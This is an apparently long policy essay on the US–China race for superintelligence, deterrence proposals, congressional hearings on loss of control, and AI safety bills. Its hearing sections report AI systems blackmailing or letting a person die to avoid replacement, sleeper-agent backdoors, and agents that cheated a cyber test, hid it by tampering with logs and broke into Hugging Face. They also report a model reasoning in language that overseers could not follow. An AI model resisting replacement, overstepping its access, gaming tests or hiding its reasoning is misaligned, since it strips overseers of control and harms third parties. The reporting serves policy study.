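*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke the attack it was supposed to make unnecessary. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, publisher of the 2023 extinction statement, wrote the paper with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, then head of Scale AI. It proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a version of mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the idea, if each power can attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, that shared vulnerability may deter both from trying to dominate through superintelligence.

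*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that China has reason to stop an American superintelligence project whether or not the project succeeds. If it succeeds, the United States may be able to dominate China. If it escapes control, it may destroy China along with everyone else. The United States has the same reason to stop a Chinese project. The paper argues that sabotage would be relatively easy, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. It concludes that a government that expects sabotage has little to gain from a bid for dominance and should not make one. According to the paper, the great powers already deter each other in this way and should try to keep the arrangement stable. The rest of the strategy is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states and to make the United States more competitive.

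In this proposal, the risk of losing control of AI gives China a legitimate interest in how safely American laboratories work, and gives the United States the same interest in Chinese laboratories, even if neither government cares about humanity in general.

The threat has to be believable, though, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it always would be. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. This uncertainty is dangerous because a leader who wrongly thinks the threat is a bluff may continue the programme until the other side attacks.

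Leaders also face an easier judgement under nuclear deterrence than under MAIM. Nuclear deterrence requires them to promise retaliation after an attack, and a missile launch is hard to miss. Under MAIM they would have to strike first, based on an estimate of how far a rival's AI had progressed. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and that current assessments are often wrong. Aschenbrenner had anticipated part of this problem, predicting in a note that there would be a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computer clusters before its lead became irreversible. He saw such attacks as a danger of the race, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that fear of them would prevent a race.

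### When each side would rather stop

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race for superintelligence: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the superintelligence. They trace the risk of war partly to pressure for faster decisions, which might tempt a weaker state to automate its nuclear launches. Another source is Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made and where China and the United States could already end up fighting.

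In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose, even if the racers are right that it would bring a decisive advantage and that states put their survival first. On those assumptions, an American project would threaten the survival of every rival and so raise the chance of war, while haste would raise the chance of losing control of the AI. If the project succeeded anyway, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive power over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman also thought that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

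A small game with invented numbers shows how the two proposals differ. Two states each choose once whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets −50. If both race, each gets 0. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, such as a loss of control, which lowers each state's payoff by a further 400. The probability of catastrophe is *p* if one state races and *q* if both do, so each state's expected payoff falls by 400*p* or 400*q*.

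| Own choice | Rival's choice | No catastrophe | *p* = 5%, *q* = 10% | *p* = 15%, *q* = 25% | Same risks, prize of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Race | Holds back | 100 | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| Hold back | Races | −50 | −70 | −110 | −110 |
| Race | Races | 0 | −40 | −100 | −100 |

At risks of 5% and 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 80 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and −40 instead of −70 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states race and end up with −40, although both would have had 50 if they had held back.

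At 15% and 25%, each state does best to match the other. If the rival holds back, holding back brings 50 and racing brings 40. If the rival races, racing brings −100 and holding back brings −110. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described, in which a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it believes the chance that its rival will hold back is above one half.

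Warnings about lost control raise a government's estimates of *p* and *q*. If its rival holds back, holding back is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 12.5%, the point at which the expected loss from catastrophe cancels the extra 50 that a lone racer gains. A government that raised its estimate of *p* from 1% to 10% would still race. If the rival races, holding back is better only when *q* exceeds *p* by more than 12.5 percentage points, because the relevant risk is the danger that a second racer adds. If *p* is 15% and *q* is 30%, holding back is best whatever the rival does. A warning therefore has most effect if it persuades a government that joining a race would add a lot of danger.

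Talk of rivalry changes the other numbers. If officials come to value victory at 150, a lone racer expects 90 and racing is again always better. These officials still believe in a 15% or 25% chance of catastrophe, and both states still end up with −100. Race-compatible rhetoric works in much the same way. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, makes winning seem more valuable, while descriptions of life under Chinese domination make being left behind seem worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors saw the same tendency in the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

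The threat of sabotage would lower the expected prize. If the prize fell from 100 to 60, a state whose rival held back would do better to hold back too, even at the lower risks. But the game's payoffs don't account for the war that such a threat might start.

The model also assumes that both states know the risks and agree on them, but real governments may not. If one state believes the risks are 5% and 10%, it will race, and a rival that believes they are 15% and 25% should then race as well, so convincing only one government of the danger may achieve nothing. The model has only two players, whereas several companies and countries might build superintelligence, and the least cautious could decide the outcome for all of them. It also leaves out people elsewhere, who would suffer the catastrophe without having had a choice.

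The states also choose only once, so they cannot slow down halfway or respond to what they see. This is unfair to Aschenbrenner, whose plan was to race first and then slow down. One racer is safer than two in the game, which supports his case, and he could argue that a two-year lead would bring *p* close to zero. However, more safety work could also increase the risk. In a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes, spending on safety could do so by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

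### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

In a trust dilemma, a widely believed claim that the other side is racing can start a race even if the claim is false. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this concern in a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race for strategic advantage. They considered the harms of both the rhetoric and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

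Futerman made the same charge against Aschenbrenner in 2024. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". Only one of the seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to the danger of AGI to humanity, and three described an existential race with China. Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to bring about the future he claimed only to predict, drawing on Sears's study of how national rivalry defeats joint action.

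His best evidence for this is the expected cost. Aschenbrenner thought the project would need trillions of dollars from Congress, which would be unlikely to spend that much unless it was convinced that the nation's survival depended on it. If Congress remained unconvinced, superintelligence might take much longer to arrive, and a pause would require governments to give up less than Aschenbrenner supposed, since they would only be avoiding an enormous expense. His forecast is therefore not purely descriptive, because it depends on persuading its readers. Futerman also complained, fairly, that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause as "clearly not the way" with very little argument.

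He doubted that an American government would ever slow down to use its lead for safety. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after the German effort had failed. In the late 1950s American officials believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead. To slow down, officials would have to stop treating speed as a matter of survival just after spending years and trillions of dollars on that belief.

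Similar language spread after June 2024. The Commission made its recommendation five months later, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the Commission and Aschenbrenner. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, proposes a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" for the free world to win the race for AGI and avert existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in 2026 that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom may sincerely believe it. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in competitive policies.

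This is good evidence of how Americans talk, but weaker evidence that the talk has changed what China does. Chinese leaders can see American export controls and data centres, and might have drawn the same conclusions even if Aschenbrenner had never written anything. Rendall and colleagues are suitably careful, saying only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

Avoiding the subject would do little to help, because somebody has to correct an official who wrongly believes that China is racing and show him evidence. Futerman also left open whether national-security officials could sway Republicans. One reader, who saw too much political opposition to any sensible measure, thought these officials might have enough influence to make a difference. Futerman replied that treating such dangers as matters of national security has a very poor record, and that Republicans care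 about other things too. He had already argued in his essay that ordinary politics could improve cyber security and the protection of model weights.

### Testing the claim that rivals will not stop

Advocates of racing reply that China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does. Shortly before he took charge of the Super Intelligence Force, Jay Clayton gave this as a reason not to pause, and others use it to argue against domestic AI rules.

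It is not clear that China is racing for superintelligence now. Rendall and colleagues find that it does not obviously talk or behave in public as though it were, and that neither China nor the United States has adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in a race for survival would be unlikely to do that. A secret programme would not appear in the public record, however. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would mobilise once it understood what AGI meant, so its inaction so far does not refute him.

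Nobody knows whether China would stop if the United States did, because the United States has not tried. Aschenbrenner made a serious argument that an agreement would fail. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be like an agreement to own no nuclear weapons at all, because one side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating once. Rendall and colleagues concede that, as algorithms improve, people may eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could not easily monitor.

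There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. Hatz cites Baker's study of nuclear inspections. Baker thinks checking an AI agreement might be no harder than the nuclear weapons checks that have already worked, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Futerman points to a difference from the atomic talks of 1946. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give it up, and neither can be sure of winning.

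Even if China will not stop, racing helps the United States only if it can keep its lead, and that requires much better security than companies have now. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, an AI Manhattan Project would probably need more protection than most of the secure rooms where Americans handle their most secret material. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that existing supply chains could let China plant backdoors in the data centres, and that moving production home would take years. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, after studying how Soviet spies got into the original Manhattan Project, expected key ideas to leak even from a project guarded as closely as Los Alamos. Rival teams would then stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work. Without good security, an American race would also speed up China's programme.

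The United States would also have to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. This is slightly harsh, since the White House accord of September 2026 mentions alignment, but the accord is voluntary and does not reserve any time for alignment work.

If rivals will not stop, the case for tighter security and more alignment research is stronger than the case for speed, because both are useful whether or not China races. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But in a study that Hatz reviews, Ding found that sharing more complex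 nuclear safety technology took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Alignment methods may well be similarly hard to share.

### What the nuclear analogy can support

All three proposals borrow from nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it for governing AI, and she lists critics' main objections to the comparison. A nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. Experts also disagree about the risks of AI, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has settled that disagreement.

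Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful because it provides terms for discussing deterrence and stability, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even a difference between the two technologies can be instructive if it explains why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker defence of the Commission's use of the Manhattan Project as a model to follow.

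Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, consider the Manhattan Project too narrow a model, without rejecting the race. They prefer the Apollo programme, which they describe as an effort by the whole of society. Apollo is a gentler comparison, but it was also an attempt to beat a rival, and they still call American leadership in AGI vital to economic and national security.

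The nuclear analogy gives weaker support to the deal Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China. He wrote that the United States had dealt with nuclear weapons by leading, sharing peaceful technology and enforcing limits on everyone else, and that no other way had been shown to work. But according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose history Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They say the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If that is right, the United States would be more likely to reach an agreement with China while neither could be sure of winning the race than after China had lost.

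## Loss of control in congressional hearings

Witnesses often had to warn Congress about loss of control at hearings on other subjects. A Senate hearing in September 2023 was about criminals and terrorists with new technology, and a House committee hearing in June 2025 was about staying ahead of China. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI itself.

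### Warnings in 2023

On 19 September 2023 a Senate subcommittee asked three specialists how advanced technology threatened national security. Most of the transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), is about misuse. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, thought Congress had neglected "catastrophic risks", such as AI that helps terrorists make unconventional weapons. She came closest to discussing loss of control when she called for AI that "cannot easily behave in unexpected ways" that harm the public.

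Mitt Romney, the senior Republican, said AI frightened him more than it encouraged him, and asked how much time the government had. Dewey Murdick, who ran a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told him there was no time to lose in collecting reports of harm. He thought "we got some time" before something like Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He said superintelligent systems did not exist and nobody really knew how to build them, but researchers should watch for signs that this was changing.

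Jeff Alstott of RAND wanted independent assessors to examine the largest models before, during and after training, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. He also wanted the government to be able to hold back a model that failed. He justified these measures mainly by the danger that a lone attacker could use AI to start a pandemic.

Eleven weeks later, Malo Bourgon made loss of control central to his case at the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that Senate leaders held with outside experts. Bourgon ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that developers would probably soon build systems that outperform people at most mental tasks. He said that developers train such systems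 without understanding how they work inside, and so cannot reliably give the systems goals that match what people want. If anyone built smarter-than-human AI without understanding it better, he argued, people would lose control of it, and the most likely outcome would be human extinction.

Bourgon wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would not build such AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Member countries would keep advanced chips in a few monitored data centres, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and export controls would stop other countries from training these systems. Members of Congress later supported chip controls for a different reason, to keep the United States ahead.

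### Beall's two races, spoken and written

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies competition with the party, held a hearing on 25 June 2025 titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. According to the transcript, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by describing a new Cold War and "the space race of the 21st century".

Mark Beall, by then head of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee about his distinction between the race with China and the race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He softened his warning when he spoke, however. In his written statement, which the U.S. House of Representatives published, he warned of an "existential crisis" if any nation developed superintelligence under present conditions. He added that the superintelligence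 race could not be won, "only survived", and that the country might need a treaty.

In his spoken testimony, he said that it "might not be hyperbole" to speak of a crisis. He left out the written text's line about survival and replaced its treaty with a "narrow dialogue" with China if uncontrollable systems looked close. He also added a request for a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponization and loss of control.

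This was probably a sensible trade, since a committee can act on a request for tests more easily than on a prediction. It also had a drawback. Beall had written that nobody could win an arms race for superintelligence, but Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, had not heard him say so. Torres later described superintelligence as the prize in such a race and said that the United States should pursue dominance in AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

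Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, held the most conventional position of the three witnesses. He thought the United States could lose by letting its fears slow it down or by carelessly letting China take its data and inventions. He did not want to leave everything to the market, and he accepted that "bad things" could happen. But when Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed, Mahnken replied "Absolutely". He suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk.

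Mahnken also worried that Chinese commanders, who in his view treat war as a science with correct answers, would let algorithms decide for them and stumble into a war. This worry seems quite reasonable, because letting algorithms decide is a version of passive loss of control. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, and calls the worry bizarre in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. But Mahnken saw the danger only in China, and American commanders under pressure to adopt AI quickly could make the same mistake.

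### Which members raised loss of control

Fourteen of the 16 members present spoke. Four of them raised loss of control, meaning they described in their own words an AI system that acts against people's intentions or that people cannot control. Another four named only dangers that came from China leading in AI, stealing it or using it.

| What they raised | Members |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat), Neal Dunn (Republican), Jill Tokuda (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
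| Only dangers from China | John Moolenaar (Republican), Ritchie Torres (Democrat), Ashley Hinson (Republican), Zach Nunn (Republican) |
| Other concerns, with or without China | André Carson (Democrat), on propaganda; Darin LaHood (Republican), on state laws; Seth Moulton (Democrat), on international limits; Dusty Johnson (Republican), on safety and speed; Shontel Brown (Democrat), on jobs; Ro Khanna (Democrat), on testing and jobs |

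A looser rule would add Johnson and perhaps Moulton. Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Four out of 14 is a respectable number for a committee whose sole purpose is to study China, and the four were split evenly between the parties. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held.

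All four also talked about China, and some mixed the two subjects. Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip of humans fighting a machine army and then warned that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". But he also said nobody should release an AGI, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe, and announced he was working on a bill to that effect.

Tokuda, from Hawaii, asked whether an authoritarian state could lose control of its own AI systems, with consequences for the whole world. She also asked whether any country, "including our own", could give rise to an independent AI actor that all the others would have to deal with. Of the questions asked, these best fitted Beall's idea of a danger to everyone. Tokuda had spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts and on who should pay for power lines, so she had to ask the witnesses to reply in writing.

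### From a warning to a remedy

Krishnamoorthi ended his questions by getting Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, to confirm that an AI system in a simulated test had let a man die so that he could not replace it. Moolenaar then asked Beall how important it was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips.

His bill would require such chips to report their location. Beall supported it, calling this one of the most critical security issues of the time, and had already told the committee that smugglers took an estimated 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. Chip controls are relevant to loss of control because a country with fewer chips will find it harder to train a dangerous system. But they don't limit what an American laboratory trains, and the system in the test was American. Bourgon's 2023 plan would have monitored American chips in the same way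 as everyone else's.

Moran, a Texas Republican, worried about AI systems that do their own research. He said they would soon write their own rules and solve problems in ways "that we can't control", and asked how the United States could benefit from this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark replied that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Moran then asked Beall what red line China must not cross. Beall said it was the point at which a system can build its successors, and that government testing had to begin there.

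Beall's answer had covered more than China. Moran "absolutely" agreed with it, compared the moment to the time when the United States became a superpower, and said, "We have to win this race." Moran did not say whether an American company should stop at the same line. That question soon became practical, as Anthropic had Claude do more of its research.

Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised the subject of talks with China. He wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken thought the world was very far from such an agreement and suggested that the United States start by leading its allies. Beall listed three subjects on which the United States needed to know what it wanted: the effect of AI on the nuclear balance, autonomous weapons, and superintelligence. Moulton's time ran out before Beall could explain what to ask for on superintelligence.

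Moulton wanted talks for a different reason than Beall. Moulton trusted Americans, but not China, to follow decent norms, and he insisted that the United States had to win the race because it would be hard to set rules from behind. An agreement based on that view would mostly restrain China, which would have little reason to sign it. Beall's argument gives both governments a reason to sign, because neither can be sure of controlling what it builds.

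### Whether Clark understated the danger

Clark told the committee that winning the race was "necessary, but not sufficient", and that developers also had to get safety right. He expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. He volunteered that Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model, had sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it, and that models from every major laboratory did similar things in tests. He asked for stronger export controls, more federal testing and faster use of AI by government, especially the intelligence agencies.

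Clark was more reassuring when members questioned him. Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether the blackmail result should worry him. Clark said it should not, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, whereas nobody would know if a Chinese model did the same. Dunn asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for months and then change. Clark said Anthropic had shown that someone could build such a "sleeper agent" into a model, and that checking one model for it would take a team about a month, to which Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

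Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether outside checks should be compulsory for some high-risk AI, even if the checkers only confirmed that a company had followed its own standards. Clark said it was "too early" because experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year.

Mowshowitz found this exasperating. He thought Clark should simply have said yes, since a government can start moving towards compulsory tests before settling their details. More generally, he accused Clark of repeatedly backing away from the real danger, and Anthropic of knowing that the situation was worse than it let Congress believe. The second charge is hard to assess from outside the company, but the blackmail result is evidence against its strongest form, because a company bent on hiding bad news would not have mentioned it.

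Clark had good reason to be somewhat cautious about discussing extinction. Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked him about "conflict of interest", mentioning that senior people at Anthropic had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded work on AI risk. Clark answered that the company had a simple goal, to win the race and make technology people could rely on. If he had talked about extinction, some members might have dismissed him as a partisan or an alarmist, and he might have lost his chance to argue for testing. Mowshowitz recognised this "strategic bind" but did not think Clark's response to it was wise.

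When Johnson suggested that safety and speed conflict, Clark said there had been no trade-off so far and compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have airbags and seat belts. Mowshowitz largely agreed about the AI of 2025 but expected real trade-offs later. The car comparison works for faults that customers notice, but it is weaker for loss of control because most of the damage may fall on people who never bought the product, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

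His reply to Khanna is harder to defend. If experts took a year to agree on tests and powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026, as he predicted, Congress would have had about six months left to pass a law. Anyone who believed that forecast had reason to start at once, and Khanna had not asked for perfect tests. Clark also told the committee that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China", but the best-known escapes of 2026 came from American companies. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* notes that Anthropic and Meta reported breaches by their own agents after OpenAI did.

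### What changed after the July 2026 breach

On 4 June 2026, a few weeks before the breach, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, chaired a House hearing on AI and cyber security. In his opening statement, transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), he asked his audience to imagine a Chinese state hacker with a model that finds unknown software flaws faster than any human team. He also feared copies of American models without their safeguards, and a world that comes to depend on free Chinese models. He mentioned agents that plan and act on their own, but as a new "attack surface", meaning something hackers could exploit.

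The Senate hearing of 30 September was titled *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it for a subcommittee of the Senate committee that had held the 2023 hearing. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the testimony of Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Painter said OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a test of their cyber skills. About 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face. They had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. The break-in was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

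Senator Hawley wanted AI developers to be liable for the damage their systems do, as other manufacturers are for faulty products. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that criminal law is poorly suited to harm caused by AI systems because prosecutors usually have to prove intent. He urged them to consider strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

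Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents without requiring Congress to decide how, which suits a legislature that knows little about training AI. It works less well for the worst accidents, because no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and no one would survive an extinction to sue.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could not follow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, answered, "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen a model from OpenAI reason partly in language that they could not understand. Hobbhahn said that training another AI to translate would be a "very brittle solution", and he had no reliable one to offer.

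The argument about China had hardly changed. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, described policymakers as "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego challenged them, finding it hard to believe that a government that restricts the internet and social media so severely would let rogue agents run loose in its own economy. His point shows that the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear losing control, though not that it would accept limits on its most advanced models.

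Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, did not treat the breach as a new kind of problem. At a hearing in July, she described how a model had broken out and attacked Hugging Face, then turned immediately to AI that designs viruses and toxins. The committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* shows that she wanted federal scientists, including biological and nuclear experts, to test the most advanced models. Like the NSA's tests, these would measure dangerous abilities more than a tendency to disobey.

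Hearings on different subjects are also an imperfect comparison, because members mostly ask about the subject at hand, whether in a committee on China or at a hearing called *Rogue AI*. The choice of subject is therefore better evidence of change than the number of questions. Hawley thought the danger deserved its own hearing, and he invited witnesses who study it for a living.

### What a hearing gives advocates

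The proposals had changed much less than the questions. In 2023 Murdick had recommended mandatory reporting of AI incidents and, in his closing remarks, changes to software liability. Alstott had asked for independent assessments throughout development. Three years later Painter wanted companies and the government to disclose more about incidents, Hawley wanted liability, and Hobbhahn wanted independent evaluations throughout development. A hearing can put a proposal on the public record years before most politicians want it, so that it is available when an accident makes it urgent.

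Hearings can also win allies. Clark did little to reassure Dunn, who then asked the witnesses to keep talking to Congress. Krishnamoorthi announced a bill in his opening statement, and Beall's classified testing programme was specific enough to write into a bill. Jim Mitre's appearance before the Senate three months earlier had achieved less.

However, members choose what to take from the record. Clark had said that winning was not enough, but Moran reminded him only that "we need to win the race", called this one of Clark's most important points, and agreed with it. Clark had made this misreading easy by putting winning first, and Beall had done the same by promising American dominance. Their warnings were compatible with racing, and at least one sympathetic listener used them to support it.

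A hearing also does not oblige anyone to act afterwards. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking the two companies to explain how their agents had escaped, and called for hearings. On 9 September Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer. He also invited its chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify on 30 September, and told the hearing that Altman had declined.

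Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, used the hearing to mock the "morally binding" accord that the White House had announced the day before, saying that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. The senators finished without agreeing on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

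## Bills from risk evaluation to a ban on superintelligence

Members of Congress were writing bills on the dangers of advanced AI well before the *Rogue AI* hearing. The table compares five bills introduced between December 2024 and September 2026 with one provision of the annual defence law. By December 2026 only the defence provision had passed, and it places duties on the Pentagon, not on AI companies.

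| Measure | Hazard | Applies to | Heaviest penalty | Sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 (December 2024) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 10 years in prison | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats, 1 independent | Lapsed |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (September 2025) | Loss of control, deception, weaponization, harm to infrastructure, liberties and jobs | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Fine of at least $1 million a day | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | In committee |
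| Defence authorization act, section 1535 (December 2025) | Adversaries' use of advanced AI, and commanders losing oversight of their own systems | The Pentagon | None | Part of the annual defence law | Law until the end of 2027 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477 (June 2026) | Loss of control, theft of models, help with weapons and hacking, automated AI research | Models that the Commerce Department designates | Fine of up to $2 million a day | 1 Republican | In committee |
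| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (July 2026) | Loss of control, resistance to shutdown, concealment, mass death or damage | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Fine of up to $20 million a day | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (September 2026) | Superintelligence | For the pause, systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | 20 years in prison | 1 independent, several Democrats | In committee |

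### Romney's bill on weapons and hacking

Mitt Romney introduced his bill two weeks before he left the Senate. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* treats advanced AI as a tool for terrorists and hostile governments, and its findings cite the 2023 hearing at which Romney had asked how much time the government had. The scheme had five steps:

1. The Commerce Department would open an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, under an official with experience in national security.
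2. The office would estimate how far a person could get towards a weapon or a cyber-attack without an advanced model. It would then design a test of how much further a model could take him.
3. A developer would have to run this test before releasing a model, and send in the results.
4. The office could spend up to 90 days on a review. If the developer had not reduced the risks enough, the office could forbid the release.
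5. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could have gone to prison. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed 18 months later, has nothing like this fourth step.

Comparing what a person can do with and without a model measures misuse well, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. The comparison doesn't work for loss of control, where there may be no attacker to help. The sponsors would also have barred the office from requiring tests for any other risk. A model that hid its abilities or resisted shutdown could therefore have passed the required tests, and the office could only have raised the problem in a study of "new risks" that it had to submit to Congress every two years.

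The sponsors' announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, presented this bill as dealing "exclusively" with national security. But Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it in the group's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks* as the first comprehensive legislation on existential risks from AI. Carson was partly right, since an engineered pandemic might threaten humanity, but the bill did almost nothing about AI systems that act on their own.

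### Hawley and Blumenthal add loss of control

Nine months later Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put loss of control at the top of their list of hazards. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the Energy Department, which looks after American nuclear weapons, to set up a programme of classified tests within 90 days. Developers would have to join and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model.

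Hawley and Blumenthal's testers would look for signs of loss of control, but they could not stop a cooperating developer from releasing its model, however badly the model did. They would write a report and recommend ways to contain the danger, and the energy secretary would propose permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. The office Romney proposed could have stopped a dangerous model, but it would have looked only for help with weapons and hacking.

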